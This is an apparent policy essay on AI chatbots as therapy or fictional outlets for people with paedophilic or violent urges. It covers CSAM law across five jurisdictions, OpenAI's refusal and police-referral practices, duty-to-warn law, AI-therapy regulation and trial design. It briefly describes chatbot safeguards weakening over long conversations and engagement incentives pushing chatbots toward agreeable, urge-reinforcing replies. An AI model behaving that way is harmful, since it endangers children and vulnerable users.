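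Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from those of a real child. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that no real child was used to make them, but it is unclear whether this defense would apply to an image from a model trained on photographs of children. The Act also bans obscene images of child abuse, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Sexual material is legally obscene only if it is patently offensive and has no serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value.

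The US Supreme Court held in 1969 that a government cannot punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that ruling to dismiss a charge of possessing AI-generated images, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. The government appealed. A clinic would gain little from the ruling, because it would have to produce or distribute the material.

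In the United Kingdom, a sexual image of a child can be illegal even if the child does not exist. The law treats an AI-generated image that looks like a photograph as a photograph, and a 2009 Act made it a crime to possess certain drawn images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes programs and online services but covers only images, so it does not apply to a chatbot that writes text. The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

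The Act has no defence for research or treatment. It protects anyone who acts "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime", and a clinician might argue that treatment prevents crime. No court has considered that argument, and staff who relied on it would risk prison. Ministers can also authorise organisations to test AI models for this kind of misuse. According to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, these could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. They would test models to make sure they cannot produce the material, whereas a clinic would want a model that can.

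The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets minimum rules for member states. It covers realistic images of children who do not exist, but a state may exempt people who make such images only for their own use, provided they used no abuse material to make them and there is no risk that they will distribute them. Of the five systems, this comes closest to legally allowing a private visual outlet. The exemption might not cover an image from a generator whose training data included abuse images. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a stricter replacement that would expressly cover AI-generated material.

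In Germany, distributing sexual content about children is a crime even if the content is plainly invented, but owning it is a crime only if it shows a real or realistic event. Germany has also banned child-like sex dolls since 2021. Its laws exempt people who are only carrying out official or professional duties, which could protect a psychiatrist who examines a patient's material but is much less likely to protect a patient who takes a doll home.

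Australia is the strictest of the five. Its laws cover written descriptions as well as pictures, and possessing a child-like sex doll can bring up to 15 years in prison. But its federal law has the clearest research exemption, a defence for scientific, medical or educational studies that a minister has approved in writing.

| Legal system | Private story about an invented child | Realistic AI-generated image | Child-like doll | Exemption a researcher might use |
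|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal to own | Illegal to make or distribute if obscene; possession at home disputed | Some states ban them | None written for research or treatment |
| United Kingdom | Generally legal to own | Illegal | Illegal to import | "Legitimate reason" for possessing an image |
| EU minimum rules | Not covered | Illegal, with an optional exemption for private use | Not covered | Left to member states |
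| Germany | Legal to own, illegal to distribute | Illegal | Illegal | Official or professional duties |
| Australia | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Research approved by a minister |

The thirty-year-old who writes stories and shows them to no one is therefore probably within the law in London and Berlin but not in Sydney. None of the five legal systems allows doctors to prescribe such material. A country could allow a trial without making the material legal for anyone else by copying Australia's approach, in which a named official approves a particular study.

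### What AI companies forbid

Most commercial AI companies have stricter rules than American or German law. OpenAI monitors for and blocks attempts to produce sexual content involving minors, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), and it reports uploads of child sexual abuse material. Its policies prohibit sexual role-play about minors. Anthropic's usage policy forbids sexualising minors even in fiction or role-play. Neither company makes an exception for treatment, so a clinic could not build a sexual outlet about children on their models.

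The clinic could instead adapt a model whose developer lets anyone download the weights. But then nobody outside the clinic would be watching for misuse, and once the new British offence comes into force, the clinic would commit it if the model made images.

In November 2026 OpenAI began adding help to its refusals. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will interrupt people who try to find abusive material, explain the consequences and direct them to support. It will also delete the conversation and suspend access to everything except the specialist support for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. OpenAI took advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and from Ó Ciardha and Scanlan, whose research on warnings suggests that the wording will affect how many people click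 for help. Users may be less willing to click if they have just read that OpenAI might report them.

The rules on violence are looser. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) accepts that people write about violence in fictional, historical and political ways, and the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning. In October OpenAI announced tighter limits. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), it will also be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account.

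The seventeen-year-old's nightly scenes about killing his classmate could well trigger this rule. Ending them is good if they are rehearsal, but if they help him cope, OpenAI will be taking away something he relies on, with no clinician to notice how he reacts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company did not define its warning signs or say how many conversations it expected to end. OpenAI could learn a lot about the rule's effects by introducing it in some places a few months before others and comparing what happened to users, but it has announced no such plan.

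### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

People rarely tell a therapist about a dangerous urge unless they expect privacy, and the law limits how much privacy a therapist can promise. The best-known limit comes from a 1969 killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

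In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police. Many other states adopted some version of this duty, although some permit a warning without requiring one. A California statute later limited the duty to serious threats against a victim whom the therapist can reasonably identify.

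British doctors have no equivalent duty, but they may break confidentiality to protect the public. German clinicians can face prosecution for breaking it except in an emergency, which helps explain how the Dunkelfeld project could promise privacy to men the police had never caught.

Under these rules, the thirty-year-old can safely talk to a therapist, because he threatens nobody and has no particular child in mind. The seventeen-year-old's fantasy involves an identifiable person, so in California his therapist would have to decide whether it amounts to a serious threat. Child abuse reporting laws go further. Since 2015, California has required therapists to report patients who admit to viewing CSAM, even if they came for help to stop. Therapists sued, arguing that the rule would keep such patients away, and in 2019 the state's supreme court allowed their case to proceed.

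William Clark, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, had similarly predicted that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that violence would increase as a result. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states before and after they imposed a mandatory duty. He estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5%. That is surprisingly large, since people in therapy commit only a small share of killings. States may also have passed the laws when violence was changing for other reasons.

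More direct evidence on sexual offending comes from a clinic in Maryland. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) studied what happened after the state began to require psychiatrists to report abuse that patients disclosed during treatment. Undetected abusers stopped coming forward and patients stopped disclosing new abuse, while the authorities did not identify more abused children. The study covers a single clinic, but the result is what one would expect from people who know their disclosures will be reported.

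### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

OpenAI now makes similar decisions about far more people than any therapist sees. In 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, its reviewers could contact the police if they judged that a user posed an imminent threat to others. Its staff applied a similar test that June when they banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police.

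By April 2026 OpenAI's stated threshold was an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time to meet it, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot all three. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that could not keep up with the disturbing material, which suggests that staffing may matter as much as the wording of the threshold.

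On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The service has more than 800 million users, so that is about one referral for every four million of them. OpenAI claims the referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Without that information, we cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

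OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. In one, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not the chatbot's replies. If true, the complaint is serious, because nobody can judge from half of a conversation whether a man was writing fiction.

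OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To be useful, the reports would need to include how many referrals turned out to be mistaken and how many people just below the threshold later became violent. OpenAI could find out the second number only with help from the police.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Its central claim is that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

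OpenAI replies that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If those counts are right, the chatbot discouraged her far more often than the published extracts suggest, but she also kept going through more than 1,800 refusals, which a human reviewer might have noticed.

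*British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, by the Canadian lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer, explains that Canadian law already recognises a duty to warn for people who create or control a source of danger. But no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes one because of what a user typed. A Californian court could rule for OpenAI on the ground that a general chatbot is not a therapist. That ruling would do little to protect a company selling a chatbot as treatment, because it would be offering something much closer to the therapist-patient relationship on which *Tarasoff* depends.

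### Whether more reporting prevents more harm

A lower threshold for calling the police would catch some attackers whom the present one misses. It could also stop people from confiding in chatbots, including some whom the chatbot would have persuaded to get help. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger, but an invented example shows what to look for.

Suppose 100 people who will otherwise attack someone confide in a chatbot each year. Under a strict threshold for reporting, the company reports ten of them and the police stop all ten. The chatbot gets another 20 to a helpline or a relative in time, so 30 attacks are prevented. Under a looser threshold, the company reports 30% of those who confide, the police again stop them all, and the chatbot still gets 20% to help. This would prevent 50 attacks if all 100 kept confiding, but only 25 if news of the reports led half of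 them to keep quiet. The looser threshold prevents more attacks than the strict one only if more than 60 of the 100 keep confiding.

The example favours the strict threshold partly because it assumes that the chatbot is good at connecting people with help. If it connected only 2% of them with help, the looser threshold would prevent more attacks even if half of them stopped talking to it (16, against 12 for the strict one). Companies that want to keep reports rare therefore have to show that their chatbots do something useful with the people they don't report.

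The balance is probably different for sexual urges. Violent attackers usually have a target, and a warning can protect that person. Someone worried about his attraction to children often has no victim in mind, so a report would protect no particular child and might end his only contact with anyone who could help. A reasonable rule would be to report a specific, current danger to an identifiable child and keep everything short of that confidential. Users should be told this plainly at the start, because someone who was vaguely promised privacy and later discovers the exceptions will warn others.

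### Rules for AI therapy products

Regulators classify health software largely by what its maker claims it does. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software meant to treat a disorder as a medical device but mostly leaves "wellness" products alone. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health products built on generative AI in November 2025, the agency had authorised none. In the EU, software that guides decisions about treatment usually needs approval from an outside body before sale. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance in 2025 on which digital mental health products count as devices.

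A chatbot sold as a treatment for paedophilic disorder would be a medical device under any of these approaches, and its maker would have to show that it was safe and effective. A companion app that offered similar conversations as entertainment would usually fall outside these rules, even though someone with the disorder could use it for the same purpose. The present rules are therefore strictest for companies that openly present their product as a treatment.

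Some American states restrict the use of AI in therapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, but lets licensed therapists use it for tasks such as administration. Nevada has barred companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it limits how their makers can sell users' data and advertise within the conversation.

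Illinois's approach would prevent most of the false reassurance that critics of AI counselling fear. It would also rule out a chatbot that coaches a man through an urge at night when no therapist is available, leaving him with general chatbots that nobody has tested for the purpose. Utah's rules are a better starting point for preventive uses because they address the commercial pressures on the product without banning it. They would not be enough for an outlet, because disclosure protects the user, while the main danger of an outlet is to a child who isn't using it.

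### An evidence ladder

Medicine tests drugs in stages so that few people are exposed while little is known about the effects. A preventive chatbot could be tested in similar stages, but a fictional outlet would have to start at an earlier one.

The first tests would not involve patients. Testers would play users who ask for reassurance, drift from an invented child to a real one or mention being alone with a niece, and clinicians would grade the replies. Such tests can find dangerous replies but can't easily rule them out. If a chatbot gives no dangerous reply in 3,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A service that handled 10,000 conversations a week would then produce up to ten dangerous replies a week. Because safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, test conversations would also have to run to hundreds of messages.

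A supervised pilot would come next, with perhaps 30 adults who already have a therapist. The therapist would read the conversations and ask about urges every week. In a group of 30, a harm that affects one person in ten would have a 96% chance of showing up at least once, but a harm that affects one in a hundred would have only a 26% chance. A pilot can therefore show that a product is obviously bad or that patients will not use it, but not that it is safe.

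A randomised trial should then compare the chatbot with the best available treatment, not with a waiting list. The fairest design would give everyone an established treatment, such as Prevent It, and randomly assign half of them to use the outlet as well. No participant would lose effective help, and the trial would show whether the outlet adds anything, which is what a clinic needs to know. Researchers should start with people who already use legal fiction of this kind, so that the trial does not introduce anyone to the material.

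After the trial, researchers would follow everyone for at least seven to ten years through police and court records, because a harm like the one suspected in the English prison programme could take that long to show. Participants would have to agree to this at the start, and some would refuse.

Before even a pilot, an outlet's designers should also have to show that a version without sexual content about children, such as a companion to talk to or fiction about adults, had been tried and had left some need unmet. Otherwise the riskiest version would be tested first.

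### How many people a trial would need

The outcome that matters most is also the hardest to measure. Suppose 1% of people in treatment would commit a contact offence during a trial, and an outlet halved this to 0.5%. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

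where p₁ and p₂ are the two offending rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the brackets come to 0.014875 and the squared difference to 0.000025, which gives about 4,700 people per group. Researchers would expect 47 offenders in one group and about 23 in the other.

| What the trial is trying to detect | People needed in each group |
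|---|---|
| Contact offending falls from 1% to 0.5%, and researchers learn of every offence | About 4,700 |
| Contact offending rises from 1% to 1.5%, and researchers learn of every offence | About 7,700 |
| Contact offending falls from 1% to 0.5%, but records show one offender in ten | About 47,000 |

The second row is the most worrying because it takes more people to detect a harm than a benefit of the same size, so a trial just large enough to show that an outlet works could easily miss that it does damage. The third row is the most realistic if researchers rely on convictions, since courts convict at most a tenth of offenders. A trial with 4,700 people in each group would need about 25 times as many as the @myTabu trial, which recruited 369. If three in ten people dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 6,700 per group.

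Several countries working together for a decade might be able to run a trial of the size in the first row for a programme like Prevent It, which reaches people online. It is hard to imagine a trial of child-like dolls recruiting 9,400 people.

### The trouble with intermediate measures

Trials will therefore rely on intermediate measures, such as weekly ratings of urges, time spent viewing CSAM, or a risk score like the one in the Swedish degarelix trial. These change often enough that a trial needs only a few hundred participants. But a treatment can improve an intermediate measure while making the outcome worse.

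That has happened in medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of those drugs with a placebo and found that they steadied the heartbeat, but more than twice as many patients died on them. The irregular beats were a real warning sign, but suppressing them with those drugs did not remove the danger, and the drugs added a new one.

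An outlet could fail in the same way. Ratings of urges would show the relief after orgasm but not an increase in excuses for abuse. They may therefore be misleading for an outlet, even though they work for a drug, which lowers desire throughout the day.

Wakeling, Beech and Freemantle (2013) followed 3,773 treated sexual offenders in Britain and found that improvement on psychological questionnaires did little to predict who would be reconvicted. The men may have learned which answers the staff wanted. Participants in a trial of fictional outlets would have an even stronger reason to report improvement if they wanted to keep their access.

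CSAM viewing is the best of the intermediate measures because it is a harm in itself, not only a sign of one. A treatment that reduced it would be worth having even if contact offending stayed the same. But a fall in viewing would not prove that assaults had fallen. Researchers should measure several outcomes, including beliefs about abuse and attempts to contact children, because an outlet might improve some and worsen others. They should decide in advance which changes would count as failure. With participants' consent, they could also use devices that record viewing automatically, though in many countries the record would be evidence of a crime.

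### Comparing the safeguards

Having a qualified clinician in charge is the most valuable safeguard, because a clinician can notice what a questionnaire misses and act on it. It also limits scale the most. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 28 times for roughly 100 people who had access to the chatbot. A service with 10,000 users would need a large clinical team to match that rate, and a company under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to replace the clinicians with a second AI.

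An independent ethics board is standard in medical research, but such boards mainly protect participants, and in a trial of outlets the people at greatest risk would be children. Survivors of abuse should therefore be voting members of the board, not just consulted at the end. Some survivors might approve a trial that others found intolerable, and if members could veto a study, trials of outlets might never start. A society might accept that because of the children's rights objection, but it should then admit that it is refusing on principle and not because the evidence is against outlets.

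Stopping rules, which tell researchers to end a trial once harm reaches a set level, are less protective than they sound. Suppose 200 people use an outlet, their normal risk of a contact offence is 1%, and the rule is to stop after six offences. If the outlet had no effect, the trial would stop by mistake less than 2% of the time. If it tripled the risk, the trial would still not be stopped almost half the time, and otherwise it would stop only after six people had offended. The rule should therefore also depend on earlier signs, such as attempts to meet a child or a sharp rise in CSAM viewing, even though some of these will be false alarms.

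Data protection matters more here than in almost any other kind of treatment, because a patient could lose his job, his family or his life if his records leaked. In Finland, a hacker stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and in 2020 began blackmailing them with notes from their sessions. Courts can also order the release of records, as one did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. American researchers can get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which lets them refuse court demands for participants' data, though it does not stop them from reporting a threat. A preventive chatbot should therefore keep as little data as possible, although deleting conversations would prevent the therapist from supervising them, and researchers would need names to follow up with patients.

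Removing engagement incentives has almost no downside and should be a condition of any licence. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to make its chatbot agreeable and hard to leave, which for an outlet would mean reinforcing the urge. A health service could pay a fixed fee per patient and reward the supplier when patients need the product less. It could also ban reminders, streaks and characters who say they miss the user.

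Age checks are essential for anything sexual or violent, but they make it harder to stay anonymous. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and lets adults it has misjudged prove their age through a verification company, Persona. It has published no figures on how often its estimates are wrong. An adult who wants to discuss an attraction to children is unlikely to send a passport photo to a verification company. A better system would have a separate organisation confirm only that someone is over 18, without learning which service they want to use or telling the service who they are.

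Adolescents need a different arrangement. Many people who are attracted to children first notice it in their teens, and the seventeen-year-old with the chatbot is the sort of person prevention should reach. An age check should keep him away from simulated killing or sexual material, but it should also give any minor who fails it a way to contact a counsellor.
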